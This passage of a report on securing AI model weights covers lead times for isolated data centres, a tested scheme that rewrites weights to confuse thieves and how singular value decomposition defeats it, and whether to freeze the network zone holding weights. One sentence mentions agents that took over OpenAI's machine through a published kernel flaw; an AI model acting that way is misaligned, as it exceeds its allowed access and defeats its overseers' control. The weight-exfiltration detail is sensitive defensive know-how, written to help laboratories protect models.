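A laboratory can find its starting date by working backwards. If it might decide in January 2029 and would need the building ready by July 2029, three years of construction must start by July 2026. Chips may need even earlier attention. Thiergart and colleagues note that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers can't influence a chip's design once it is finished. A laboratory that wants accelerators to protect their own memory has to ask for this while the manufacturer is still deciding on the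 architecture.

Early planning means paying for something the laboratory may never use. If shielding costs $10 million during construction and $60 million afterwards, installing it early saves money on average when the chance of needing it is above one in six. Counting the delay from rebuilding an occupied data centre would lower that threshold.

The draft is only version 0.1, and its rules may change before anyone finishes a building. A laboratory should start with features that would be useful under any likely version, such as enough space and electricity at one site, and put off buying equipment that it can add later.

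At Anthropic, this work has competed with more urgent repairs. In May 2026 the company moved the deadline for its prototype of an isolated research environment from 15 May to 30 September, so that the people building it could work on general hardening. In October it reported that it had examined the systems that would take longest to adapt to run in isolation. It also added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. The delay was defensible because a company with weak ordinary security gains little from an isolated network, but projects with the longest lead times are also the easiest to postpone.

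### Changing the weights to confuse a thief

Moving-target defences change constantly so that what an attacker learns soon goes out of date. Brown and colleagues tested a version for model weights, in which the server regularly rewrites them without changing what the model does.

The method uses the fact that part of a language model depends only on the product of two matrices, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K. The server chooses an invertible matrix O, multiplies one of them by O and applies the matching inverse to the other:

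(O⁻ᵀW_Q)ᵀ(OW_K) = W_QᵀO⁻¹OW_K = W_QᵀW_K

The same thing works with ordinary numbers. Multiplying 6 by 5 and dividing 2 by 5 gives 30 and 0.4, whose product is still 12. A thief who copies the 2 before the change and the 30 after it gets a product of 60. Similarly, someone who copies the weights slowly, over many changes, should end up with pieces that don't fit together.

However, the thief in this scenario controls the server and can read both matrices at the same moment. Brown and colleagues showed that he can use singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, to convert each version to nearly the same form before sending it out. A little training corrects the remaining differences. They took a layer from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, inserted it into a smaller model, and recovered its performance within tens of training steps.

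Recovering every layer at once was much harder. Brown and colleagues suggest rebuilding the model layer by layer, but they tried only the first steps, and only on small models. They also tried adding noise to the weights, which increased the error in the thief's reconstruction by nearly 50 percent and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 6 percent. However, they expect that a skilled thief could filter the noise out. They conclude that the scheme is not enough by itself.

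Constantly rewriting a model's weights may delay a thief, who has to do extra computing on the server and risks being noticed. But it also requires a service with permission to rewrite the weights on every machine, which gives intruders another target. Constantly replacing credentials is more useful, because a stolen token stops working when the company cancels it, while stolen weights keep working whatever the company does to its own copy.

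### Whether to freeze the most sensitive zones

If every change can open a gap, a company has reason to change the zone that holds its weights only rarely. Suppose it makes 20 changes a day to its network on 250 working days a year, and one in a thousand opens a serious gap. That is five gaps a year. At the same rate, a zone that changes once a month would have one about every 83 years. The real difference is probably still large, but smaller than this, because a monthly update bundles many changes together and is harder to review. A stable zone is also easier to monitor.

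The main objection to a frozen zone is that it doesn't get security fixes. Its old software keeps running as new flaws are published, and after a year an intruder who reaches the zone may have several ready-made exploits to use. Isolation makes the flaws harder to reach but doesn't remove them. The agents that took over OpenAI's machine through the published kernel flaw were already inside its network.

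Few fixes are urgent enough to break a freeze. Paubox reports CISA's analysis of one large federal agency, where only 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day category and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. The agency isn't an AI laboratory, but the proportions suggest that a company could update its weight zone monthly and keep a separate emergency procedure for the few flaws that can't wait. That procedure should still require testing and two approvals, because an intruder could otherwise pass off their own change as an urgent fix.

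Anthropic has tried a temporary freeze on training environments, rather than on a network. By spring 2026 it was producing these environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software behind them, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems and reinstated them only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through afterwards, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

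A freeze like this is most useful for giving a company time to catch up on overdue reviews. For permanent use, it is more practical to copy the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which keeps the weight enclaves under strict control and lets the surrounding network change quickly. The drug-discovery company could do the same on a small scale by updating its weight store and serving machines once a month and letting its sandboxes change daily. It would then have to watch the connections between the two groups most closely, because a change to the sandboxes can create a new route into the weight store or serving machines even when those machines haven't changed.
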